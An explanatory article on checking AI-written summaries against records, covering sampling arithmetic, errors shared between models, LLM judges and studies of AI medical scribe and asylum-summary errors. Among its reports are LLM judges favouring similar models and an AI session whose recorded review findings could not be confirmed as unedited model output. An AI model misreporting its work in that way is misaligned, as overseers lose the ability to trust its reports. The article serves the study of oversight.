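# Checking AI-Produced Analyses Against Records That AI Has Written or Selected

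## What is a primary record, and why does checking a sample against it find errors?

Spot-checking is a way to test a body of work that is too large to recheck in full. The checker picks a random sample of claims from the work, looks up the document behind each one and notes where the two disagree. Auditors test company accounts this way, and organisations that use AI to summarise large numbers of documents can do the same with the summaries.

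Suppose an AI system summarises 10,000 case files for a government department. The summaries contain claims such as "she left the country in March 2021" or "two earlier applications failed". An overseer cannot reread every file, so she draws 60 claims at random and checks each against its file. All 60 agree, and she concludes that errors in the summaries are rare. Whether that conclusion is justified depends partly on simple arithmetic and partly on where the files came from, which is harder to assess.

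The summaries in this example are the *analysis*. A *primary record* is the document or data against which someone checks a later claim. Here it is the case file, and elsewhere it could be a clinical note, an invoice or a computer log. Many primary records are based on a *raw capture*, which is what a sensor or recorder stored of the event, such as audio or video, before anyone summarised or rewrote it. For example, a visit to the doctor may produce an audio file (raw capture), a note in the patient's chart (primary record) and, a year later, a line in a hospital-wide study (analysis). A *spot-check* compares a random sample of the analysis's claims with the primary records. "Primary" refers to a document's role in the check and doesn't guarantee its quality, since the note in the chart is itself somebody's account of a conversation.

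The Home Office, the British interior ministry, runs a system much like the imagined one. It uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to summarise transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. During the pilot, specialists reviewed every summary before a decision-maker used it and removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information, according to the department's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). In April 2026 the Home Office gave the tool to asylum caseworkers across the department and replaced full review with sampling. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports from freedom of information replies that specialists have since checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45, or 22%, failed.

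The transcript is the primary record in that check, and it suits the purpose well because the summarising model had no part in producing it and someone present at the interview could correct it. Norris (2026), then the responsible minister, told Parliament in *Asylum* on 21 April that the Home Office did not use AI software to transcribe asylum interviews. Illingworth notes that claimants may correct the interview record, though they never see the summary.

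### Two directions of checking

Each of the overseer's 60 comparisons starts from a claim and goes back to the record to check whether the event happened. Auditors call this testing for *occurrence*. They also test for *completeness*, which means starting from a list of events that somebody else kept and checking whether any are missing from the records. The audit evidence standard *AS 1105* defines both terms. It is issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States.

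Neither direction can replace the other. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the companion standard on sampling, shows why with an example. An auditor who suspects that a company has left sales out of its books won't find the missing sales by sampling the recorded ones. She has to sample from a source that would include them, such as shipping documents, and look for shipments that were never recorded as sales.

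Summaries have the same problem. If a summary leaves out that a claimant described being tortured, a checker who samples its sentences won't find the omission, because the summary contains no false sentence on the subject. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* reports omissions of this kind in AI summaries of care notes. Words such as "disabled" and "complex" appeared significantly more often in descriptions of men, while similar needs in women were more likely to be left out or described in milder terms. A summary that omits or softens a woman's needs in this way might still pass a check of every sentence against the notes.

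The Home Office's marking form partly checks in the second direction. One of its five criteria, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. But Illingworth points out that a low relevance score cannot fail a summary. A summary fails only if it scores low for factual consistency or is judged no use for getting oriented in the case. A specialist could still fail a badly incomplete summary on usefulness, but the 22% does not measure how often omissions occur.

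The Home Office responds that decision-makers still read the transcript. Norris (2026), in a second answer headed *Asylum*, told Parliament that they must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Illingworth replies that the 23 minutes per case saved in the pilot came from time spent reviewing transcripts, so the tool saves that time only to the extent that decision-makers read the summary instead of the transcript.

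A checker who read the transcript would find what the summary left out, but would need something from outside the file to find what the transcript lacks, perhaps the interpreter's notes or a list of the interviews that the department booked.

### Independence, integrity and completeness

A spot-check can find an error in an analysis only if the record differs from the analysis on that point. Three properties make this likely, and a record can have any two without the third.

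*Independence* means that the process behind the record does not share the analysis's causes of error. Suppose a social worker's AI tool turns a home visit into a written note and adds suicidal thoughts that nobody voiced. CARE (2026), a British charity reporting on research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, describes real cases of erroneous warnings of suicidal ideation in official care records. Suppose also that nobody alters the note afterwards and that every visit has a note. A second AI system then summarises the council's files and repeats the warning. The overseer samples that claim, opens the note, finds the warning and counts a match.

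*Integrity* means that the record has not changed since it was stored. Suppose a supplier bills a customer for £4,000, and the customer's staff change the figure in the stored copy to £40,000. The supplier had nothing to do with the later analysis, and no invoice is missing, but the checker now compares the claim with a false figure. To guard against this, the PCAOB has auditors test whether a company has modified electronic information it received from outside, or test the controls that should prevent such changes. A record that was false when it was stored can still have integrity.

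*Completeness* means that the record includes every event it should. Suppose a ward clerk who doesn't know about the analysis writes accurate entries by hand for eleven of the twelve patients admitted one night, and nobody tampers with the book. Checking those entries would find no errors, but the twelfth patient is missing from the book, and therefore from any analysis of the book and any sample of either.

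Integrity and completeness are easy to confuse, because a log that passes a technical test looks finished. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, constructs a case to pull them apart. A firm's AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as sending email, keeps a log with a cryptographic signature, and the signature verifies. The log lists three external emails with attachments. The mail gateway, a server which every outgoing message must pass and which the agent does not control, shows four from the agent's account. (Zhao leaves open who sent the fourth, since a person may have used the same account.)

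The agent's own log cannot establish that a person approved every email the agent sent in March, however many approved emails it contains. If the agent had also sent an unapproved email and not logged it, the log would be identical, and a checker who read only the log would reach the same verdict. A verdict that the claim is true would then be wrong. A single unapproved email is enough to refute the claim, provided the record of approvals is complete.

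### What 60 matches are worth

Where the record does have these properties, the value of a sample follows from a little probability. Let *e* be the share of the analysis's claims that are wrong and *n* the number of claims that the overseer draws at random. A single claim is right with probability 1 − *e*. All *n* are right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. The chance of meeting at least one error is therefore

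1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

With an error rate of *e* = 5% and a sample of *n* = 60, the chance that all 60 are right is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, so the overseer encounters at least one error about 95% of the time. A sample of the same size is much less likely to include an error when errors are rarer.

| True error rate | Chance of at least one error in 60 claims | Claims needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
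| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95.4% | 59 |
| 1% | 45.3% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5.8% | 2,995 |

The overseer knows her result and wants the error rate, so she needs to run the calculation in reverse. Setting (1 − *e*)^60 equal to 0.05 and solving for *e* gives about 4.9%. Finding no errors in 60 claims therefore puts the error rate below about 4.9% with 95% confidence. The 95% describes the reliability of the method. If 4.9% or more of the claims were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain no errors at most one time in twenty. If the analysis made only one claim per file, her 60 matches would still be compatible with nearly 490 wrong claims among the 10,000.

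Auditors use the same numbers. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor checks a sample of 60 items and can tolerate a deviation rate of 5%. If she finds no deviations, she may accept the result. If she finds two or more, she may judge the risk that the true rate exceeds 5% to be too high. The margin is small because one deviation raises the upper limit on the true rate from 4.9% to about 7.7%, and two raise it to about 10%.

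According to the PCAOB, population size has virtually no effect on the sample an auditor needs unless the population is very small. The formula shows the same thing. If 5% of claims are wrong, 60 draws have a 95.4% chance of including at least one error, whether there are 10,000 claims or ten million. This weakens one criticism of the Home Office. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a report by the British digital-rights campaign Open Rights Group, objects that specialists checked just 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July 2026. (Illingworth estimated the total, about 70,000, from average monthly caseloads.) But if the specialists drew their 203 summaries at random, the result puts the failure rate at around 17% to 28% whatever the total was, which is precise enough to cause concern. Open Rights Group also stresses that the rate is higher than in the pilot, but the comparison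 is loose because the pilot's reviewers removed summaries for missing information and the later form does not directly fail them for that.

How the checker draws the sample matters far more than what fraction of the items it includes. Every item must have a chance of selection, as the PCAOB requires; otherwise the result applies only to the items that could have been selected. The formula assumes that the checker notices every mismatch and that the record is right. If the record repeats an error, the error looks like a match and isn't counted in *e*. The formula also counts all errors equally, so a wrong postcode adds as much to the tally as an invented diagnosis. If such inventions occur once in a thousand claims, 60 comparisons will most likely miss them all.

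### Where AI enters a record

An AI system can come between an event and its record by writing, transforming or selecting the record.

AI writes the record when it turns a conversation into a note. CARE, again drawing on the Ada Lovelace Institute's study, reports that 85 British local authorities use AI transcription tools in social care and that 98% of general practitioners have access to such a tool, though access is not the same as use. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, the institute's Imogen Parker (2026) thinks the tools could give social workers considerably more time with the people in their care, but warns of serious consequences if nobody reviews the output properly. Using AI notes as the record also threatens the independence of a spot-check, because an overseer who checks an AI summary against an AI note is comparing two machine accounts of the same conversation.

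Transformation changes an existing record, as when software turns speech into text, a paper form into a searchable file or a blurred image into a sharp one. The first property at risk is integrity, because the version the overseer opens may differ from what the recorder or filing clerk stored. Scanning software that reads a 3 as an 8 changes the record just as a dishonest bookkeeper would, but without a motive that might prompt someone to look. The PCAOB therefore makes the reliability of a digitised document depend on the controls over its conversion. If the analysis also used the converted text, the record loses its independence too. The tools used in social work can transcribe a visit and then write it up in one pass.

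Selection determines which documents people see without changing their wording. Software may select which files to keep or delete, or which ones a search returns, and either choice can leave the record incomplete. A second Home Office tool of this kind, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarises official notes on conditions in claimants' home countries. In its pilot, users reported that it gave sufficient information and references for 82% of queries. But they were judging only what the search returned, and would not have seen any relevant note it missed. An overseer who samples from the search results has the same problem, because the sample cannot include documents the search left out.

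## How much does a spot-check detect when the record repeats the analysis's errors?

The 95% chance of catching an error in 60 claims depends on the record being right wherever the analysis is wrong. The invented warning of suicidal thoughts was a *shared error*, a mistake that appears in both the analysis and the record, so comparing the two could not reveal it.

Let *s* be the share of the analysis's errors that also stand in the record. If 5% of the claims are wrong and the record repeats four in every five of those errors (*s* = 0.8), only one claim in a hundred is both wrong and at odds with the record. The overseer can find only those. The visible error rate is therefore

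*e*(1 − *s*)

and putting it in place of *e* in the earlier formula gives the chance of meeting at least one visible error among *n* claims:

1 − (1 − *e*(1 − *s*))^*n*

Only identical errors count towards *s*. If the truth is 2021, the summary has 2019 and the file has 2020, the two still disagree and the error stays visible. For a true error rate of 5% and a sample of 60, the formula gives these results:

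| Share of errors repeated in the record (*s*) | Visible error rate | Chance of at least one visible error in 60 claims | Upper limit on the true error rate after 60 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 95% | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 78% | 9.7% |
| 0.8 | 1% | 45% | 24% |
| 0.95 | 0.25% | 14% | 97% |

The last column starts from a clean sample, not an assumed error rate, and gives the upper limit on the true error rate. Sixty matches put the *visible* rate below about 4.9% with 95% confidence, and dividing that by 1 − *s* gives the limit on the true rate. At *s* = 0.8, the overseer who thought at most 490 of her 10,000 claims were wrong could have more than 2,400 errors. At *s* = 0.95, her clean sample rules out almost nothing.

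Values this high can arise in ordinary circumstances. Suppose that 4% of the claims in a set of notes are false, and that a summariser copies them faithfully while adding errors of its own to another 1%. Then *e* is 5% and *s* is 0.8. If the developer reduces the summariser's own errors to 0.1% of claims, the true error rate falls only from 5% to 4.1%, but the chance that 60 comparisons all match rises from 55% to 94%. The same would happen if people had written the notes, because the summariser would copy their mistakes too.

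### Why a larger sample does not help

Suppose the overseer compares all 10,000 claims with the notes instead of a sample. She finds 100 mismatches, so the visible error rate is exactly 1%. The analysis could contain 100 errors, none of them repeated in the notes. It could also contain 500 errors with 80% repeated (*s* = 0.8), or 2,000 with 95% repeated (*s* = 0.95). The comparison measures only the product *e*(1 − *s*), where *e* is the analysis's true error rate. A larger sample makes the estimate of that product more precise but doesn't separate *e* from *s*.

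The 100 mismatches may not all be errors in the analysis, because the record can be wrong where the analysis is right. Medical researchers have long had this problem with *reference standards*, the established tests they use to judge new ones. If they treat a faulty standard as perfect, they count its mistakes as the new test's, as Hui and Walter (1980) point out in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*. Their example is a diagnostic computer program that looked worse than it was because its evaluators took the physician's opinion as correct. Walter and Irwig note that it is tempting to assume a senior clinician is always right. An imperfect standard can bias the result in either direction, as Umemneku Chikere (2020) also warns in *A Comparison of Methods to Assess Diagnostic Performance*. The analysis looks worse than it is when only the record is wrong, and better when both share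 an error.

### How often do different AI models make the same mistake?

An organisation might hope to keep *s* low by having one company's model write the notes and another's analyse the original recordings. Neither model would then copy from the other, and *s* would depend on how often they make errors in the same places.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that both got wrong. On the public leaderboard Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average across pairs was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. On the leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42%. Most of those questions had ten options, so random choice would give only 13%. Models from the same company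 chose the same wrong answer more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges to mark other models' answers without an answer key. Each judge inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given them too.

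The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, whereas *s* covers every error in the analysis. So *s* also depends on how often the second model errs on the questions the first got wrong. If it erred on two-thirds of them, for example, *s* would be 0.67 × 0.6, or about 0.4.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two good models agree on most questions simply because both are right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will be right together on 81% of questions and wrong together on 1%, which makes 82% the overlap to expect by chance. The basic measure is

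(observed overlap − chance overlap) / (1 − chance overlap)

so an observed overlap of 91% would score 0.5. Their version also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and takes account of the probability each model assigns to each option. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. The more capable the models were, the more alike their mistakes.

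In a second experiment, nine models graded free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key, and gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The preference remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. They acknowledge that they did not show that similarity caused the preference, and that their similarity measure covers multiple-choice answers but not free text.

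Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. The models were right about 92% of the time, but when one was wrong, another was wrong too in 64% of cases, 7.7 times the rate expected if their errors were unrelated. The figure was 72% on 300 pairs from a safety dataset. With only two options, two models that are both wrong have made the same mistake, so these percentages come close to measuring *s* directly for this task. If they applied to the overseer's 60 claims, her 95% chance of finding an error would fall to 66% or 57%.

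Detection is even less likely when the same model writes both the analysis and the record. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on questions about medical images. When a model answered wrongly, it was asked again about the same image without being shown its first answer. In 79% of cases, the new answer was identical to the old error or compatible with it. At *s* = 0.79, the overseer's chance of detection would be about 47%.

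One reason to discount such figures is that some questions are hard. When Hossain and colleagues allowed for how difficult each pair was for leading models, the correlation between those models' errors fell from about 0.47 to 0.28. But this is little help to an overseer, because the errors are shared whatever their cause. If a patient mumbles, for example, both systems may mishear the same word.

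The other is that answer keys contain mistakes, and when the key is wrong, two models that are both right will appear to share an error. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) identifies such mistakes in several widely used tests, including MMLU-Pro, which Goel and colleagues used. These mistakes probably account for only a small part of the overlap. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates, and their errors correlated at 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme values. Removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

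Adding more AI-written records helps less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which by a standard formula makes the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same quality. Human annotators also share errors, but Kohli estimates that they do so less, with panels equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes.

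### When an AI-written record is still informative

A record from an AI system can still expose errors in an analysis if the record's own errors are different. If 5% of claims were wrong and the record repeated 30% of those errors (*s* = 0.3), 60 comparisons would have an 88% chance of finding at least one error. A human-written file could expose far fewer errors if the analysis copied from it.

There is reason to expect a lower *s* for notes than for the tests above, because a date or a dose can be wrong in many ways and two unrelated misreadings will seldom match. But a statement such as "no known allergies" can be wrong in only one way, which makes it more like the two-option tests.

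How much a spot-check detects also depends on what each system had to work from. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), a model can usefully check output from an identical model if it looks up a source the first one missed or focuses on a single claim. Shared blind spots persist when nobody examines the claim or the available evidence cannot settle it. By the same reasoning, an AI note made from a recording could still expose errors in an AI analysis of laboratory results.

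Choosing a very different model also reduces the correlation, but it can make the record less accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models (ones that anybody can download), but the small models were wrong about a third of the time. On those averages, a small model would still err on roughly four in ten of the pairs that a leading model got wrong, and would produce many mismatches where the leading model was right. A record has to be accurate as well as independent to keep *s* low on yes-or-no questions.

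A low correlation on one task does not carry over to another. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.12 between a Claude and a Gemini model across 62 tasks, whereas in Kohli's panel the Claude and Gemini models had the highest correlation of any pair, at 0.60. An overseer therefore has to measure *s* on her own material.

### Checking a subsample against the recording

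The most direct way to measure how much a spot-check detects is *double sampling*, which statisticians worked out around 1970. It combines an easy but fallible check of many items with a laborious but accurate check of a few. Here, the checker compares many items with the AI-written note and a few with the raw capture, such as the audio.

Suppose the overseer compares 1,000 random claims with the notes and finds 988 matches and 12 mismatches. She then listens to the recordings behind all 12 mismatches and 200 randomly chosen matches.

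1. Among the 12 mismatches, the analysis was wrong in 10. In the other two the note was wrong, and the analysis was right because it had also drawn on a hospital letter.
2. Among the 200 matches, 8 claims (4%) contradict the recording. These are shared errors.
3. If 4% of all 988 matches are wrong, they contain about 40 shared errors.
4. The 1,000 claims therefore contain about 10 + 40 = 50 errors. The true error rate is about 5%, and *s* is about 40/50, or 0.8.

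Using the notes alone would have given an error rate of about 1%. The new estimate is of the right quantity, but it is rough. Finding 8 errors in 200 is compatible with an error rate of 1.7% to 7.7% among the matches, which puts the overall error rate between about 2.7% and 8.6%.

The notes contributed little in this example. If she had ignored them and checked 200 random claims against the recordings, she would have expected to find about 10 errors, which gives a range of 2.4% to 9.0%. That is nearly as precise as the estimate she made using the notes, and it doesn't require the 1,000 comparisons. Comparing claims with the notes helps more when *s* is low, because it then finds most of the errors by itself.

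Double sampling assumes that the recordings still exist and settle the claims in question, that the overseer selects the matches at random, and that her check against the recordings is accurate. If, instead of listening to the recordings, she reads a transcript from the software that produced the notes, her check may repeat the errors that the notes share with the analysis.

### Planting known errors

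An overseer can also plant errors in the analysis and count how many the checkers find. If they find 30 of 40, they are probably missing about a quarter of the real errors that the record makes visible, and she can raise her estimate of how many of those there are. She then removes the planted errors from the analysis.

AI checkers can miss many of the errors in such tests. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) used 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all apparently generated by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a different model found 56.7%. The improvement may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model.

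In Song's experiment, the AI session that hosted the same-model reviews transcribed their results into files without keeping the raw output. For one run, 92% of the reported findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. Song could not confirm that these findings were unedited model output and excluded the run.

Planting errors in the analysis measures whether checkers notice mismatches, but it cannot measure *s*, because the planted errors are deliberately left out of the notes. To measure *s*, the overseer needs an event whose true content she knows. She could have actors play patients from a script, run the recordings through both the note-taking system and the analysis, and compare each output with the script. If the analysis makes 50 errors and 35 of them also appear in the notes, *s* is 0.7. A visible error rate of 1% in the real files would then suggest a true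 rate of about 3.3%.

This works only if the staged visits produce the same kinds of errors as real ones, and they may not if the actors speak clearly and nobody interrupts them. Inserted errors can mislead in other ways too. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* describes a test that pairs a deliberately terse answer with a detailed one containing an inserted flaw. The answer key lists the terse answer as better, although its brevity can be a worse fault than the flaw.

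### Combining several imperfect sources

If no recording exists and staging events is impractical, evaluators can sometimes estimate error rates from fallible sources alone. Hui and Walter showed how to do this with two tests for a disease and two populations. Each person falls into one of four groups: positive on both tests, negative on both, positive on only the first, or positive on only the second. The four shares add up to 100% in each population, so each population provides three independent numbers, for a total of six. There are also six unknowns, namely the false positive and false negative rates of each test and the true frequency of the disease in each population.

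One study estimated how often two skin tests for tuberculosis miss cases, using results from 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. It put the disease at 2.7% in the first group and 71.7% in the second, and estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. An earlier study of patients with laboratory-proven tuberculosis had found miss rates of 3.0% and 3.3%. An overseer could use the same approach for a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a patient has diabetes. The analysis would be one test and the record the other, and the patients would come from two clinics, one where diabetes is common and one where it is rare.

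The method needs the disease to differ in frequency between the populations and the tests to have the same error rates in both. It also needs the two tests' errors to be independent given the true state, which Hui and Walter thought reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Shared errors break this last condition. Torrance‐Rynard and Walter examined the consequences for methods of this family in *Effects of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic test performance*. An extreme case shows how shared errors can make the estimated error rates too low. If the analysis and the record make exactly the same mistakes, they never disagree, and an estimate of no errors in either fits the data perfectly. A pharmacy's dispensing log would make a better second source for the diabetes question than another AI note from the same consultation.

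## How often are AI-written medical notes wrong?

An analysis based on medical notes repeats their mistakes, so how much a spot-check misses depends partly on how often the notes are wrong. Several teams have measured how often these errors occur with *ambient AI scribes*, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note.

An AI scribe records the conversation on a phone or computer, and speech recognition software turns the audio into text. A language model then picks out what seems medically relevant and writes it up under headings such as history, examination and plan. The clinician should read, correct and sign the draft, and the signed note goes into the patient's record.

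Errors can enter at each stage. The speech software may mishear a drug's name, and the language model may leave out a symptom or fill a gap with something plausible. A scribe that works from sound also misses anything nobody says aloud. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in nursing at Columbia University, told the medical publication Federal Practitioner that scribes systematically under-report physical findings that a clinician notices but doesn't mention.

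The next doctor prescribes from the signed note, the hospital bills from it, auditors use it to judge the quality of care, and researchers use it as data. For example, *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (2026) compared notes from annual check-ups to see whether the documentation and treatment of psychiatric symptoms differed when doctors used a scribe. If a scribe tends to leave out such symptoms, the notes will differ even where the conversations were the same.

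### What three commercial scribes got wrong

One of the most detailed counts comes from Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*. They did the work at Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI, and none of the products they tested was their own. They ran the same 142 consultations through three unnamed commercial scribes. No real patients took part. In 57 of the consultations, British primary care clinicians talked to actors. Another 45 were simulated American visits, and Fox and colleagues wrote the other 40. One product wrote two versions of each note, and the scribes produced 565 notes in all.

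AI models did the counting, in three steps:

1. Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times. Eleven of these passes each looked for one known type of error, such as a wrong dose, and the twelfth looked for anything else. Together they produced 13,678 candidate errors.
2. The same model rated the importance of each candidate. Fox and colleagues dropped those it rated low, which left 5,898.
3. Two models from different companies, Claude Opus 5 again and GPT-5.5, read the full note and transcript and tried to refute each candidate. When they disagreed, a third model, GPT-5.4, decided. In the end, 618 candidates survived.

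These 618 verified errors were in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3%. Different passes often found the same error, and Fox and colleagues estimate about 265 distinct errors. On a written clinical scale, 476 of the 617 graded findings were critical, meaning they could plausibly change treatment or affect safety.

Two of the three products wrote up physical examinations for telephone calls. Fox and colleagues found such errors in ten consultations. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note had a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. A later reader would assume that a clinician had seen the rash.

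The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medicines. One patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but her medication list included nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe entered an aspirin allergy. That could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Scribes also recorded plans as completed actions. One note listed a heart tracing as done in the clinic that day, but the patient still had to book it.

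The second largest group was invented identities. A man who gave his name as John Smith became "a 32-year-old woman", and a patient whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. The test may exaggerate this problem, because the scribes had no patient file, while a scribe in a real clinic may already have the patient's name and sex. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error from 31.3% to 24.8%.

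The rate was also higher for the recorded British consultations (43.4%) than for ten scripts that one of the authors had written without knowing which errors the study would look for (13.5%). It ranged from 21.3% to 42.3% across the three products, but Fox and colleagues warn against ranking them. Two products worked from audio, while the third received a transcript and so could not make speech recognition errors.

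Two clinicians checked samples of the results without knowing which candidates the models had upheld. A physician among the authors agreed with 20 of 21 verified errors, and a clinician not otherwise involved in the study agreed with 12 of 12. This suggests that few of the 618 are false alarms. But the samples also included 13 candidates that the models had refuted, and the clinicians judged all 13 to be real errors. The models may have been too strict, or clinicians may tend to agree with any supposed error they are shown. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which, because the clinicians rejected only one of the 46 items they saw.

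An overseer who samples individual claims needs to know what share of statements are wrong, which can be much lower than the share of notes with an error. Asgari and colleagues (2025), whose results Fox and colleagues cite, had 50 doctors review 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found invented content in 1.47% of them. (Some of the team had ties to a scribe vendor.) If an analysis copied such sentences faithfully, checking 60 of them against the transcripts would turn up at least one invention about 59% of the time, while checking them against the notes would never turn up any.

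### How the review instruction changed the error rate

Fox and colleagues also measured how far their result depended on the way they had counted. They did this by changing one thing, the instruction to the reviewing model:

1. They drew 115 of the 565 notes, which had 1,295 candidate errors between them.
2. They looked up how Claude Opus 5 had originally judged these candidates. Its instruction had been to refute a candidate if there was any defensible way to do so, and to refute when in doubt. It had upheld 121 of them, or 9.3%.
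3. They gave the same model the same notes and transcripts, with the same settings, but a more lenient instruction. It should now uphold a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected, even if the point was minor or arguable.
4. The model upheld 1,023 candidates, or 79.0%. These included all 121 from the first time.

They also had the separate verdicts of GPT-5.5 under the strict instruction, so they could compare four ways of reviewing the same notes:

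| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 deciding splits | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The measured share of notes with an error could therefore be 28%, 55% or 97% for the same notes. The rate depends partly on which models searched for errors, which models reviewed them and what instructions the models received. Fox and colleagues do not claim that any of the four figures is the true rate, because they had no answer key.

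Much of the gap comes from disagreement about what counts as an error. When text was under the wrong heading, the strict panel upheld 4.3% of the candidate errors and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%. Whether a misplaced sentence matters depends on who will use the note. A misplaced allergy could mislead a doctor who checks only the allergy list, but a researcher who searches the whole text would still find it. An organisation that wants to use notes as a record should therefore decide which errors would affect its own claims before it measures how common they are.

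According to Fox and colleagues, research teams at two scribe vendors have reported similar effects with their own products. At one, the rate of flagged content fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when reviewers accepted reasonable clinical inferences as supported by the conversation. At the other, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working without help found them in 6.2% of the same notes. NHS England tells organisations adopting a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate, but a supplier could meet that request with either the 24.4% or the 6.2% figure.

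The method used to find errors also affects which kinds appear most common. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025), medical residents and researchers read scripts from 11 real consultations aloud to two commercial scribes. The residents then checked the notes and found 127 errors, spread over 31 of the 44 notes (70%). Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's, compared with 23.1% in *One note in three*.

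The scribes that Fox and colleagues tested didn't necessarily omit less. The study's models flagged many possible omissions, but the strict panel upheld only 6.1% of them, compared with 24.6% of suspected fabrications. Fabrications are easier to confirm because a reviewer only has to check whether the statement is in the transcript, whereas confirming an omission means judging whether the fact belonged in the note. A model re-examined 40 of the rejected omissions and found that the panel had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

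### Can an AI reviewer find what a note leaves out?

Omissions are a particular problem for automated checking. A common way to check AI-written notes is to use an *LLM judge*, a second language model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested such judges in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion to their count of scribe errors.

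They took notes they had checked and repaired and made a flawed copy of each, removing one fact in 293 copies and adding or altering one in 202. Judges then assessed the flawed and intact versions separately. If ties count as half, a judge guessing at random would rate the flawed version lower 50% of the time. Across eight designs, the judges rated it lower 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one had been removed.

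In practice, nobody has an intact version to compare against, so the judge has to decide from a single note. The two designs that flagged the most notes caught 40% to 42% of those with a missing fact but also flagged 32% of the intact ones. Rewording the instructions and taking several votes did not produce a usable detector. Fox and colleagues suggest that this is because asking in general whether anything is missing gives the model nothing specific to look for.

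The judges did better when they first listed the facts that the transcript established and then checked whether each one was in the note, which auditors would call a test for completeness. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of intact notes. It still missed more than six in ten of the flawed notes, and it cannot be used if the organisation deletes the transcript along with the audio.

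These results may understate what judges can do. Most of the tests used one GPT model with step-by-step reasoning switched off, a setting that Fox and colleagues chose to reflect the cost limits of everyday use. A Gemini model that used one of the original designs and was allowed to reason flagged about 20% of notes with an omission and no more than 3.6% of intact notes. But like the GPT model, it was much better at detecting additions and alterations than omissions.

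### Ontario's test of 20 scribes

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) includes results from a much wider range of products. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, had drawn up a list of approved AI scribes for doctors and other health workers. As part of the selection, it gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals evaluated the resulting notes.

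All 20 vendors that Supply Ontario approved had submitted notes with errors. Nine systems invented content, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that the doctor had found no masses. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

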